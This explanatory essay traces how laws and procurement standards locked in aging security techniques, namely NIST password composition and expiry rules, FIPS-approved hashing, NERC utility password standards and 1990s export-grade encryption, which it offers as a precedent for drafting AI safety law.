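# When laws and procurement standards fixed weak security techniques, and what this means for AI safety law

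## How a security technique becomes a legal requirement

Since the 1970s, governments have written specific security techniques into laws, regulations and purchasing standards, such as a form of password, a length of encryption key, a type of protective software or a tested version of a product. Computers get faster and attackers learn, so a technique can lose its value within a few years, but the rule that names it usually changes much later. Six such cases now have a record long enough to study. Lawmakers who have begun to name safety methods for artificial intelligence (AI) face the same drafting choice.

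A mild case, still ongoing in the US federal government, concerns stored passwords. A well-built website runs each password through a hashing scheme, a calculation that is easy to perform and impractical to reverse, and stores only the result. A thief who copies the file has to guess passwords and put every guess through the same calculation, so a good scheme makes each guess take a lot of computation. PBKDF2, a scheme published in 2000, does this by repeating a simple calculation many thousands of times. Newer schemes such as Argon2 are "memory-hard", meaning that each guess also ties up a block of memory, which removes much of the advantage of cheap special-purpose chips. Paragon Initiative Enterprises (2016), a software security company, listed the schemes that cryptographers still accepted and described PBKDF2 as the worst of them in the opinion of "nearly everyone except FIPS" (the Federal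 Information Processing Standards).

US federal agencies must follow the Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes. When an agency encrypts data, it must use a cryptographic module (the hardware or software that performs the encryption, tested as one unit) that has passed official validation. NIST regards any other cryptography "as providing no protection", according to a statement quoted in Vaughan's *The Brown M&M's of NIST 800-53* (2024). Data encrypted with a stronger but unapproved method therefore officially counts as unprotected. Software vendors design their products to meet these rules. Curity's *FIPS-Approved Cryptography* describes a login server with a mode for customers bound by the standards. In that mode, the server accepts PBKDF2 and one other older password-hashing scheme but rejects bcrypt, a scheme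 on Paragon's list that most specialists prefer to PBKDF2.

After reviewing its 2010 recommendation on password hashing, NIST (2023) decided to approve a memory-hard scheme as well, but said that drafting had "not yet started". The notice still contained those words when NIST updated it in February 2025. NIST's current password guideline, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, recommends an approved scheme from the latest revision of that recommendation or from updated NIST guidelines. PBKDF2 is not broken, and an agency that sets the number of repetitions high enough protects its users fairly well. But the gap between what engineers would choose and what counts as compliance has lasted for years, even though nobody has defended it strongly.

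### Naming the method or naming the result

A rule that approves only certain hashing schemes is prescriptive because it names the technique to use. A performance-based rule states the required result and leaves the technique open. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), a report on a workshop of US regulators and researchers, treats the two as ends of a spectrum. For stored passwords, "hash them with PBKDF2" is at the prescriptive end. A rule at the other end might be "a thief who has the file and a million dollars to spend must not be able to recover one password in a hundred within a year".

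Most rules fall somewhere between the two. In the workshop's example, a regulator can require that vegetation beside railway tracks not become a fire hazard or block the view, or that it stay at least three feet from the track. Both rules state a result, but the three-foot rule leaves far less to judgement. In a 1988 car-safety case cited by the Mercatus Center, an American court saw little difference between requiring that a driver be able to see in the dark and requiring that the car have lights. *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, in The Regulatory Review, quotes the White House budget office as saying that a rule only one method can satisfy should not be called a performance standard. The number of methods that would satisfy a rule is therefore more informative than its label.

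Legislators, inspectors and many firms have sensible reasons to keep choosing prescriptive rules, although economists tend to view such rules poorly. Prescriptive rules make clear what is required. Coglianese and colleagues report that small firms in particular may prefer to be told exactly what to do rather than pay to find their own solution, and that larger firms worry a loosely worded goal gives inspectors too much discretion. Inspectors worry about that discretion too. Those who had spent their careers using equipment checklists found it hard to start judging whether a plant was performing well, and some workshop participants thought the change might take a generation.

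It is also easy to check. An auditor can see in minutes whether a server uses an approved cipher. It is harder to tell whether the server is secure, because a year without a known break-in may mean good defences, luck, or a break-in that nobody noticed. The workshop participants said that regulators likewise cannot directly measure performance in preventing nuclear accidents and other rare disasters, so they have to predict it from models, and a firm may interpret its own model too favourably. Even simple checks cost money. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker 2024) cites US Defense Department estimates of about $14,300 a year for a contractor that assesses its own cybersecurity and $37,000 for one that needs an outside assessment and certificate. The department had reason to want outside assessors. A 2019 audit of nine contractors, which had been trusted to report their own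 compliance, found them failing many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. The auditors could establish this because the controls were specific enough to check.

A prescriptive rule also protects those who comply. Under Massachusetts law, a company must notify residents after a security breach involving their personal information. According to a summary by the law firm Constangy, taking encrypted data counts as a breach only if the thief also gets the key. The Massachusetts Legislature defined "encrypted" as transformed by "a 128-bit or higher algorithmic process" that leaves a low probability of reading the data without the key. A company that loses a laptop can therefore settle much of its legal position by checking whether the encryption was at least 128-bit, which it could not do if the law only required it to encrypt "adequately".

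The drawback of prescribing a method is that nobody has to ask how much safety it delivers. Several workshop participants noted that prescription can hide that uncertainty. This does not make performance-based rules better in general. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) warns against treating them as a panacea. In a later presentation, Coglianese notes that systematic evidence on either design is lacking and that people use the labels inconsistently, which makes evidence harder to gather.

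### Seven routes to binding force

How a technique becomes compulsory determines who can later change the requirement and how long that takes.

Only a legislature can amend a statute. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.326*, from the 2009–2010 session, was an early attempt to fix the state's 128-bit definition of encryption. It would have dropped the number and allowed any algorithmic process "or an alternate method at least as secure". The number is still in the statute, although the state's consumer affairs department can define the term further by regulation.

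**Regulation.** An agency can amend its own regulation, but only through formal rulemaking. The US rules on electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs require the module that signs a prescription to be validated under FIPS 140-2, the federal standard for cryptographic modules. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) identifies the edition by its date, May 25, 2001. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference, and a newer edition has no force under the regulation until the agency amends the text. The successor, FIPS 140-3, took effect in September 2019, according to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*. In July 2026 the government's online code, the eCFR, still specified FIPS 140-2.

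A security technique can become a legal requirement through a **mandatory government standard**, which a technical body writes and public agencies must follow. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher from the 1970s, became binding on federal agencies this way.

**Purchasing condition.** A government can also bind private firms by refusing to buy from those that do not comply. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 gave NIST the job of writing security standards for federal systems, including those that contractors run, and procurement rules then put NIST's controls into contracts. For example, defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must "employ FIPS-validated cryptography", a requirement that Traefik's *FIPS 140-2 Sunsets in September 2026* quotes from NIST's list of controls. The federal government awards more than $760 billion in contracts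 a year, according to Schoemaker, and suppliers often extend the same practices to their commercial customers. As a result, the government's purchasing condition became what Schoemaker calls a worldwide "de facto standard".

**Licence or export condition.** In the mid-1990s, an American company could generally export mass-market encryption software only if it used one of two named ciphers, RC2 or RC4, with a 40-bit key. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) describes the policy and its problems.

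Card companies impose the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard on banks by contract, and the banks impose it on shops that take payment cards. In most places no legislature has passed it. For years the standard required password changes every 90 days.

**Guidance that auditors treat as law.** NIST wrote its password guideline for people logging in to government systems, and its *Authentication and Authenticator Management* states that it is not meant to constrain other uses. Organisations outside government could use the 2017 version "on a voluntary basis" (NIST, 2017). But auditors need a standard to measure companies against, and this one is free, detailed and official. *NIST password guidelines* (Vicente, 2026), an article for corporate compliance and audit teams, tells companies with older password rules that they are "out of step with current NIST guidance". If an auditor says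 the same, the company will probably not argue that the guidance is voluntary.

These routes often combine. The prescription rule is a regulation that uses a government standard, and contractors must meet the same standard as a condition of sale. So when NIST revises a document, it changes only one of the texts that require the technique.

### Keys and exhaustive search

Several of the cases depend on the length of an encryption key. Encryption scrambles data by a mathematical procedure, and the key is the secret number that controls the scrambling. Even someone who knows the procedure needs the key to unscramble the data. Blaze and colleagues compare a good cipher to a well-made combination lock. A burglar who cannot hear or feel the mechanism can only try one combination after another. Cryptographers call this method exhaustive search, or brute force.

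Key length is the number of bits, each a 0 or a 1, in the key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the attacker's work and ten added bits multiply it by 1,024. At one billion guesses a second, trying every key takes 2ⁿ/10⁹ seconds, or about 1,100 seconds for a 40-bit key.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at one billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
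| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years |
| 90 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 39 billion years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²² years |

On average the attacker finds the key halfway through the search, so the expected times are half of those in the table. A billion guesses a second was feasible even in the 1990s. Blaze and colleagues put the price of a custom chip that tested 200 million keys a second at $10, excluding design costs, and five such chips reach the rate in the table. Splitting the search among more machines also shortens it in proportion to their number. A million machines, each making a billion guesses a second, would try all the 56-bit keys in 72 seconds, but even a billion of them would need several hundred times the age of the universe to try all the 128-bit keys.

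Blaze and colleagues point out that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one, so the extra computing rarely explains why a rule sets a short key length. They also calculated that if the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, an attacker can break keys one bit longer every 18 months, or about 14 bits longer after 20 years. They put the minimum for 1996 at 75 bits and, to allow for two decades of progress, recommended at least 90 for new systems.

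Key length sets only an upper limit on strength, because a flaw in the cipher may let an attacker break it without searching through the keys. A law that specifies 128-bit keys therefore rules out only brute-force attacks. Passwords are much weaker than their length suggests, since people do not choose them at random and attackers try the likely ones first. This is why the hashing scheme matters so much. If checking one guess takes 100,000 repetitions of the basic calculation, hardware that could have made a billion guesses a second can make only ten thousand.

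### Four ways for a mandated technique to be weak

"Weak" covers several different failures, and they call for different remedies. The cases that follow include all four of the ones below.

Some techniques were weak on purpose. The officials who limited exported software to 40-bit keys already knew that attackers could break them, so proof of this could not by itself persuade them to lift the limit.

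Some requirements had little evidence behind them from the start. Rules that made users mix capitals, digits and symbols in their passwords seemed sensible, but the people who wrote them had little data on how users choose passwords. Better research could have corrected such rules before anyone adopted them.

A technique may also be sound when a government adopts it and become weak later. DES is the standard example. Blaze and colleagues write that many people recognised at the time of adoption that its 56-bit key would be dangerously short before the end of the century. When a technique weakens this predictably, a drafter can put an expiry date in the rule. Software flaws are discovered on no regular schedule, and they also weaken validated products. Users of these products can end up years behind on code they cannot patch, a complaint that Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running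 Old Code* makes about security hardware.

The last failure is the hardest to detect through compliance checks, because a technique can meet its specification, and so pass inspection, while protecting against the wrong threat. South Korea's compulsory banking software encrypted the connection between customer and bank, but criminals attacked the customer's own computer.

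## Password composition and expiry rules

Composition rules require users to mix character types in a password, such as capitals, digits and symbols, and expiry rules require them to replace the password on a schedule. For about two decades most large organisations applied both, often because an auditor, a customer or a regulator expected it. Evidence from 2010 onwards counted against both rules, and in July 2025 NIST prohibited them in its guideline on logging in to government systems. American electric utilities must still enforce both, and the next version of their standard does not take effect until 2028.

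### Machine-made passwords and the one-year limit

Expiry came first. In April 1985 Brand and Makey (1985), in *Department of Defense Password Management Guideline*, recommended that military computers generate passwords themselves, since people pick ones that are easy to guess, and that nobody keep a password for more than a year. They connected the lifetime to the risk of guessing with a short formula:

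P = L × R / S

L is the lifetime of the password, R is the number of guesses an attacker can make per unit of time, and S is the number of possible passwords. P is the probability that the attacker guesses correctly before the password expires.

Brand and Makey's worked example was a real dial-up network on which an attacker could try 8.5 passwords a minute, or 12,240 a day. To keep the chance of a correct guess (P) at one in a million for a year, the number of possible passwords (S) has to be about 4.5 trillion, which takes nine random letters. Six months requires half as many possible passwords, but still nine letters. They remarked that the lifetime was "not the critical factor here" as long as users changed their passwords once a year. Under their formula, cutting the lifetime from a year to 90 days divides P by about four, while adding one random letter divides it by 26.

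The yearly limit was also meant to lock out anyone who had learned a password undetected. *Password Usage* (1985), published seven weeks later by the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), added that changing the password reduces the old risk to zero if the new one is "totally independent of the old password". Randomly generated passwords meet this condition, but passwords that people have to think up every few months may well not.

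*Password Usage*, Federal Information Processing Standard 112, bound federal agencies from June 1986. A password needed at least four characters drawn from a set of at least ten, so a four-digit PIN complied, and it could last up to a year. "Composition" meant the set of characters that a password *may* contain. The Bureau discouraged purely alphabetic passwords but did not require a mixture. It described its aim as a "fundamental performance standard", and it required each agency's security officer to record and justify the values chosen for ten factors. In the appendix's sample systems, password changes ranged from yearly for low-risk systems to monthly for the most sensitive.

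### The entropy estimate of 2004

In December 2003 the White House budget office told agencies to sort their online services into four levels of assurance, and asked NIST for technical guidance on each (NIST 2004). NIST released a draft of its *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, Special Publication (SP) 800-63, in January 2004 and the first edition in June. Bill Burr, a NIST engineer, wrote Appendix A, the part that became famous.

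Burr needed a way to say how hard a password is to guess. He used entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a computer picks a password of *l* characters at random from an alphabet of *b* characters, its entropy is

H = log₂(bˡ)

Eight random characters from the 94 on a standard keyboard therefore have about 52 bits. For passwords that people choose themselves this figure is far too high. Burr had no collection of real passwords from which to calculate a better one. He turned instead to experiments by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had asked people to guess the next letter in a piece of English text. They found the first letter hard to guess and later letters progressively easier. From this Burr built an estimate in steps:

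- The first character counts for 4 bits.
- Each of the next seven counts for 2 bits.
- Each character from the 9th to the 20th counts for 1.5 bits, and each one after that for 1 bit.
- A composition rule that demands capitals and non-alphabetic characters adds 6 bits.
- A check against a dictionary of at least 50,000 common words and passwords adds up to 6 bits, a bonus that shrinks to nothing at 20 characters.

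For an eight-character password with no checks, the sum is 4 + (7 × 2) = 18 bits, equivalent to a random choice among about 262,000 possibilities. Adding either the dictionary check or the composition rule raises it to 24 bits, or about 17 million possibilities, and adding both raises it to 30 bits, or about 1.1 billion.

| Length | No checks | Dictionary check | Dictionary check and composition rule |
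|---|---|---|---|
| 8 characters | 18 bits | 24 bits | 30 bits |
| 12 characters | 24 bits | 28 bits | 34 bits |
| 16 characters | 30 bits | 32 bits | 38 bits |
| 20 characters | 36 bits | 36 bits | 42 bits |

By these figures, a 16-character password with no checks is as strong as an eight-character one with both. A reader in 2004 could have concluded from the table that length was a fair substitute for symbols.

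The estimate was used to check whether a password system met a requirement about results. At the second of the four levels, an attacker who knew only a user's name and guessed at the login page could have at most a 1 in 16,384 (2⁻¹⁴) chance of success over the life of the password. A 30-bit password meets this limit if the system allows fewer than 2³⁰ / 2¹⁴ = 65,536 failed attempts in that time. In Burr's example, the system locks an account for 24 hours after six failures, which limits the attacker to 2,190 guesses a year. Users in the example changed their passwords every two years, which allowed at most 4,380 guesses. At that rate, they could have kept a 30-bit password for almost 30 years and still met the requirement.

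Without the six bits for composition, the limit in this calculation falls to 1,024 attempts, which the attacker reaches in under six months. Burr gave no derivation for the number six, and his own remarks hardly support it. He expected users to satisfy such rules "in the simplest and most predictable manner", with a capital at the start, punctuation at the end, or a dollar sign in place of an "s". He thought the benefit was "probably modest", and he warned that rules meant to make passwords look random would backfire, because people would write the passwords down and stick them to their monitors.

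Burr also called the resemblance between passwords and English text "a big assumption", and told readers to treat the figures as "a very rough rule of thumb". NIST wanted better data, but the administrators who had it were understandably reluctant to share it. The appendix also offered an alternative to composition rules, in which a system could score each password by the same method and accept any that reached a minimum. Burr's example, "IamtheCapitanofthePina4", scores 45 bits, far above his sample threshold of 24. This would have been close to a performance-based rule, although the accuracy of the scores depended on Burr's rough estimates.

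### Burr's regret and the case for the defence

In August 2017 Burr, then 72 and retired, told the Wall Street Journal, "Much of what I did I now regret." He added that complicated password rules drive people "bananas" and that people choose bad passwords anyway. Many outlets repeated the story. Reilly (2017) wrote in *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong* that the appendix recommended using a range of characters and changing passwords every 90 days.

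The appendix contains no 90-day rule. That interval was in circulation, notably in the payment card standard, but it did not originate in this document. In the appendix's two examples, users change their passwords every two years and every ten years. The ten-year example had been a five-year one in NIST's January 2004 draft, which set a stricter limit on guessing. The appendix also did not make composition rules compulsory, since a designer could reach the same estimated strength with a longer password. Burr's apology covers the rules that organisations adopted in NIST's name, which were cruder than the ones he had written.

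According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, Burr looked for empirical data, found none, and was under pressure to finish quickly. Sophos News' *Why NIST’s Bill Burr shouldn’t regret his 2003 password advice* defended the advice itself. Many people at the time used passwords like "password123", and giving no advice, or heavily qualified advice, would not have stopped them. Switching to "P@ssW0rd123!" may help one person, but when everybody makes the same substitutions, attackers learn the pattern.

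This defence seems right for 2004, when NIST had to publish something and Burr acknowledged that he was guessing. It is weaker for what came afterwards, because the rules spread without the caveats in the appendix, and NIST took years to act on data once it became available.

### How optional advice hardened

Slashdot's *The Man Who Wrote the Password Rules Regrets Doing So* quotes the Wall Street Journal's description of the appendix as "a sort of Hammurabi Code of passwords" for federal agencies, universities and large companies. Branstad and Gallegos's *Auditing Password Usage* had similarly recommended the 1985 standard to auditors, soon after its publication, as a yardstick for checking password controls. IdenTrust's *What is a FIPS112-compliant password?*, a help page from a digital certificate issuer, describes a compliant password as having at least eight characters and a mix of capitals,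 lower-case letters, digits and punctuation, and recommends changing it every three months where practical. The actual standard, which NIST withdrew in February 2005, allowed a four-digit PIN.

In both cases, people came to read a permissive text as a strict rule, which was also easier to audit. An auditor can tell from a screenshot whether a system requires a symbol in passwords, but checking that an attacker's chance of success stays below 1 in 16,384 requires data on how users choose passwords, which even NIST did not have.

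NIST then built the strict reading into its catalogue of security controls, from which agencies and many contractors take their obligations. CSF Tools' *IA-5(1): Password-Based Authentication* reproduces the version in the catalogue's fourth revision. The system had to enforce a minimum complexity, including a mix of upper-case letters, lower-case letters, numbers and special characters, and a minimum and maximum lifetime. NIST left each organisation to fill in the numbers, but an assessor would still expect a maximum lifetime from an organisation that doubted the value of expiry.

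### What the leaked passwords showed

The data Burr had lacked became available when attackers broke into websites and users' passwords leaked. By 2010 researchers had several such collections, the largest with more than 32 million passwords. A team led by Matt Weir ran cracking programs against them and compared the results with NIST's estimate. In Security Boulevard's *New Paper on Password Security Metrics* (2010), Weir reported that the estimate matched neither the passwords people use nor the way attackers crack them. He considered this the most important part of the work, because the estimate was the theoretical basis of "most password creation policies out there".

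As an alternative, the team proposed using their cracking program, which ranked passwords by probability, to check new passwords. A website would let people create passwords however they like and reject only those the program rated too probable. This is the same idea as Burr's scoring option, but it uses real passwords instead of Shannon's English text.

Bonneau, in *The science of guessing*, analysed anonymised statistics on the passwords of almost 70 million Yahoo users and concluded that no sample of realistic size is enough to estimate either Shannon entropy or the average number of guesses an attacker needs. Both depend heavily on rare passwords, most of which appear once in a sample or not at all. So even if administrators had given Burr their files in 2004, he could not have filled in his table reliably. But he could have measured how many accounts fall to the first thousand or million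 guesses, which is mostly what a defender wants to know.

NIST now explains the failure of composition rules much as Burr had predicted it. *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to NIST's current guideline, gives the example of a user who would have chosen "password". The user picks "Password1" if the rules require a capital and a digit, and "Password1!" if they also require a symbol. The 2004 method gives "Password1!" 27 bits, 21 for its ten characters and 6 for composition, which is equivalent to 134 million equally likely choices. An attacker who has seen other leaked passwords will try it almost at once. Burr's dictionary check, properly applied, would have rejected it, but a website that enforced only the composition rule would have accepted it.

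NIST bases its current emphasis on length partly on *Of Passwords and People* (2011), in which Komanduri and colleagues measured the effects of different composition policies. Researchers later ran guessing programs against passwords that people had created under various policies. Those created under the policy that required only length resisted guessing very well compared with the others.

NIST points out that phishing and keystroke-recording programs capture a complex password as easily as a simple one, so the dispute is irrelevant to those attacks. A thief who steals the password file can guess without the login page limiting the attempts. At a billion guesses a second, the thief can try all 2³⁰ possibilities for a 30-bit password in about one second. If slow hashing cuts the rate to ten thousand a second, the same search takes about 30 hours. Burr calculated his figures only for guessing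 at the login page, so companies that relied on them to protect a stolen file were misapplying them.

A forced password change shuts out an intruder only if the new password cannot be predicted from the old one, a condition the National Bureau of Standards stated in 1985. Burr told the Wall Street Journal that most people make minor changes that are easy to guess, and the newspaper gave the example of changing "Pa55word!1" to "Pa55word!2". An intruder who has the first will try the second next. Expiry still helps against an intruder who does not bother to guess, or when the victim picks something entirely new. But every change takes up every user's time, and by the 1985 formula expiry adds less protection against guessing than one extra random letter.

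### From recommendation to prohibition

Weir published his summary in October 2010. In December 2011 NIST issued a revision of the guideline, which had grown from 54 pages to 109 and still included the entropy appendix, as Morgan (2011) told a mailing list of university administrators in *Password scheme design tool*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre lists password guidance from 2015 that already took the position NIST adopted in its complete rewrite of June 2017, according to Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London.

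The rewrite reversed the advice but did not make the new advice mandatory. Verifiers, the systems that check passwords, "SHOULD NOT impose other composition rules" and should not make users change passwords periodically, according to text a commenter quoted in riffraff's thread *NIST to forbid requirement of specific passwords character composition*. NIST uses "should not" to discourage a practice and "shall not" to prohibit it for anyone who claims to follow the guideline.

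NIST (2025) reports that the next revision took almost four years, with two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments. The final text appeared on 31 July 2025. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) states that verifiers "SHALL NOT impose other composition rules" and "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically". They must force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. A password must have at least 15 characters if it is the only proof of identity, or at least eight if it is used with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. Verifiers must also limit failed attempts and let people use password managers.

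One part of the 2004 appendix, Burr's dictionary check, survives as a compulsory blocklist of common, expected and compromised passwords. It is the only restriction on password content that NIST still permits. The check always had a clearer purpose than the composition rule, because it stops attackers from getting in by trying popular passwords. Burr calculated that if one user in a thousand chooses one of the two most popular passwords, an attacker who tries both on 700 accounts has an even chance of getting into at least one.

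Weir's results came nearly seven years before NIST advised against composition rules and almost 15 years before it prohibited them. A ban on a practice known to be bad is still a prescriptive rule, but it leaves the alternatives open. NIST's prohibition remains voluntary guidance outside government.

NIST has not removed the old rule from all its documents either. CSF Tools' *03.05.07* reproduces the password control from the latest revision of NIST's list for contractors that handle sensitive government information. The control requires a blocklist, in line with the new thinking, but it also requires contractors to enforce "composition and complexity rules", with a blank for the rules themselves. A contractor could presumably fill in only a minimum length, but one with a cautious assessor may prefer to keep requiring capitals, digits and symbols.

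### Electric utilities until 2028

The old rules became binding law most clearly in the American power industry. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the companies that run the grid, and these standards become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. An early version of the standard on system security, reproduced in TIBCO's *CIP-007*, required passwords to have at least six characters, combine letters, numbers and special characters, and be changed at least once a year.

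Where a password is the only check on a user, NERC's *CIP-007-7* requires at least eight characters and "three or more different types of characters", or as much as the equipment supports. For the more important systems, the utility must also enforce a password change "at least once every 15 calendar months". NERC's board adopted this version, the newest, in May 2024, seven years after NIST had advised against both rules. A utility that followed NIST's 2025 guideline on its more important systems would violate the standard.

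The standard also grades violations in a way that shows how a checkable rule can displace judgement about risk. A utility that enforces a password change one month late commits a violation of the lowest grade. If more than 18 months pass without a change, the violation is "severe", the same grade as having no method for making users log in. The grades alone do not determine the penalty, but they show a compliance manager with limited time which deadlines to watch.

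Manufacturers also design products around the rule. Schneider Electric's *Password complexity and minimum length enforcement* describes settings on its power meters that help customers meet an earlier edition of the standard. Utility equipment stays in service for a long time, and NERC lets a utility substitute an equally effective protection if it can show that an old device cannot comply. A utility whose equipment can enforce expiry does not get this exception, even if its engineers consider expiry useless. Its best option is to add a second factor to the login, because the composition and expiry rules apply only to systems that rely on a password alone.

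The rules may make some sense in a substation, where an old controller cannot compare a new password with a list of leaked ones and several technicians may share an account. *Compliance Is Not Security* (2021), from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, offers a different defence. It describes the standards as the lowest acceptable level of performance, "not intended to keep up with the rapidly changing world of cyber security", and gives the eight-character minimum as an example of a requirement that had fallen behind. This defence is reasonable for a low minimum length, because a utility can choose longer passwords, but it does not work for expiry, because a utility must keep changing passwords even if it would be more secure to stop.

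NERC wrote the new version to let utilities run several virtual computers on one physical machine, which the old wording made difficult. Passwords were not a reason for the change. FERC approved the standard, with some errors corrected, in its order of 19 March 2026, *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). The commissioners' main worry was that utilities would decide for themselves when their equipment could not comply, with no duty to report it, so they ordered NERC to set criteria and collect reports. The new standards take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), almost four years after NERC's board voted for them. If the board dropped the expiry rule now and the change took as long, utilities would have to keep enforcing the rule until about the end of 2030.

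## Export-grade encryption

Password rules were meant to make systems safer, but in the 1990s US officials limited the strength of exported encryption to keep foreign communications readable. To comply, American companies built a deliberately weak mode into the software they sold abroad. The government lifted most of the limit in January 2000, but the weak mode stayed in web servers. In 2015 and 2016, researchers published three ways to use it against people with up-to-date browsers.

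### A munition under American law

During the Cold War the United States classed encryption as a munition. An exporter needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications. Reason's *Code Words* (1992) reports that the NSA used the regulations to block even antivirus software. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study for Congress, the State Department had no deadline for its decisions, and no court could review them. Each licence also had to name the actual customer. Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005) points out that companies selling through resellers often did not know who that was.

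On 17 July 1992 the government and the Software Publishers Association agreed on a quicker way to export mass-market software with encryption. Software that used RC2 or RC4 with a 40-bit key could be exported under the Commerce Department's lighter rules. If the software used public-key encryption to agree on that key, the public key could have at most 512 bits. The software had to prevent users from changing either limit. To check a product, the State Department sent the company test data and a key, then compared the encrypted result with the correct output.

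The State Department published these conditions in a newsletter rather than in the Federal Register, the official journal of US regulations, so it could change them without public consultation. Few binding rules are so easy to update. The 40-bit limit still stayed in place for more than four years, while computers became several times faster, because the officials in charge did not want to raise it.

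The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit on exported encryption and suspected that it was a political compromise. Diffie and Landau estimate that in 1992 a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month. Garfinkel, in *NSA allows encryption*, quoted a critic who expected products with such keys to spread "a false sense of security". Officials accepted that the world's financial system needed strong encryption, so they let companies export products made only for banking, with keys of any length.

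### Arguments for and against the limit

Senior intelligence officials accepted that strong encryption would spread and that they would lose access to more and more traffic. They wanted export controls to delay this. Licensing also let officials influence product design, because a company that wanted to export had to show the government how its product worked. In *Encryption Export Policy* (White House, November 1996), President Clinton also justified the controls on the grounds that international criminals who used encryption could threaten the safety of Americans at home and abroad.

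There was a good case for the policy as a way to gain time. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and very few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. Critics replied that strong encryption was already available everywhere, and cited a survey by the security company Trusted Information Systems that counted 1,181 products worldwide by March 1996. But when the National Research Council's committee read the brochures and manuals of some foreign products, it found elementary mistakes, including a British product that accepted a single-character key.

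The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption, but it also noted that major powers used their own ciphers, which American export rules could not weaken. The limit therefore mainly exposed businesses and private individuals, including many Americans, although the law let Americans use any encryption they liked. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 40-bit version for download and sold a 128-bit version in boxes in the United States and Canada. Far more Americans used the download because it was more convenient. Other companies made only an exportable version, because about half their sales were abroad and supporting two versions was expensive. Diffie and Landau think the government came to value the controls at least as much for this effect at home as for their effect abroad.

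By the mid-1990s people outside government could break the exported encryption too. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, used about 120 workstations and a few larger machines to find the 40-bit key to a message sent with Netscape's browser in eight days. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same, also in eight days, with one $83,000 graphics computer.

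### Relaxation, 1996 to 2000

The National Research Council recommended letting companies freely export products that used DES with a 56-bit key. Tech Monitor reported that the council also wanted the threshold "adjusted upward periodically as technology evolves". The limit would then have been reviewed regularly instead of staying fixed.

The Clinton administration did not adopt the schedule. It moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, through an interim rule published in the Federal Register on 30 December 1996, and gave the Justice Department a vote on export policy. It also let companies export products with longer keys if they agreed to build in key recovery, which allows a third party to supply the key to the police. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes the terms at each stage.

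| Date | Main terms for exporting commercial encryption |
|---|---|
| July 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys |
| End of 1996 | 56-bit keys if the maker agreed to develop key recovery within two years; keys of any length with key recovery |
| September 1998 | 56-bit keys without that commitment; longer keys for insurers, health care and some other users |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length, after a one-time review, except to seven countries that the US listed as supporting terrorism |

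The last change came under pressure from Congress. A bill to free encryption exports had passed five committees and was headed to the House floor when Vice President Gore announced, on 16 September 1999, that the administration would change the regulations itself. By doing so, it kept the power to change them again. Diffie and Landau also attribute the change to open-source collaboration among programmers around the world, which no export office could control, and to the US military's desire to buy ordinary commercial products with good encryption. Some countries had already made their own arrangements. South Korea, for example, had developed a cipher for its online banks.

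The new rules allowed companies to sell strong encryption, but they did not oblige anyone to remove the weak kind.

### Weak options in the TLS handshake

Netscape designed SSL, the protocol now called TLS, while the 40-bit limit was in force. A connection starts with a handshake, in which the browser lists the cipher suites (combinations of encryption methods) it supports and the server picks one. Green (2015), in *Attack of the week*, explains that American servers had to serve both domestic browsers with strong encryption and exported ones with weak encryption, and that the designers used this negotiation to find the best suite both sides supported. The weak suites became known as "export-grade".

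The designers had to weaken three things. In RSA, the server publishes a large number *N*, the product of two secret prime numbers. The browser uses *N* to encrypt a secret, and only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt it. The export version limited *N* to 512 bits, short enough for an attacker to find the primes.

The second was Diffie–Hellman, in which the two sides build a shared secret together. They use a prime *p* and another number *g*, both public. The browser picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder of *g*ᵃ after division by *p*, and the server does the same with a secret number *b*. Each can then calculate the remainder of *g*ᵃᵇ, but an eavesdropper has to work out *a* or *b* first. The export version limited *p* to 512 bits. Mathematicians have methods for both problems that are far faster than trying every value, so 512 bits gives less protection than a comparison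 with 40 bits suggests.

The third was the key that encrypts the web page itself. In SSLv2, the version Netscape released in 1995, an export connection sent all but 40 bits of this key unencrypted.

SSLv3 replaced SSLv2 in 1996 but kept export suites, as did TLS 1.0, which the internet's standards body published in 1999. Adrian, in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, asks why anyone would standardise them when the regulations were already being phased out. After 2000 they survived mainly because removing them seemed to bring no benefit. Princeton CITP's *FREAK Attack* notes that some software still depended on them. Modern browsers did not request them, so leaving them enabled on a server seemed harmless, and the conventional advice to administrators was to support every cipher for compatibility. In 2005, five years after the rules changed, the developers of the Apache web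 server built a new 512-bit prime for export connections into it.
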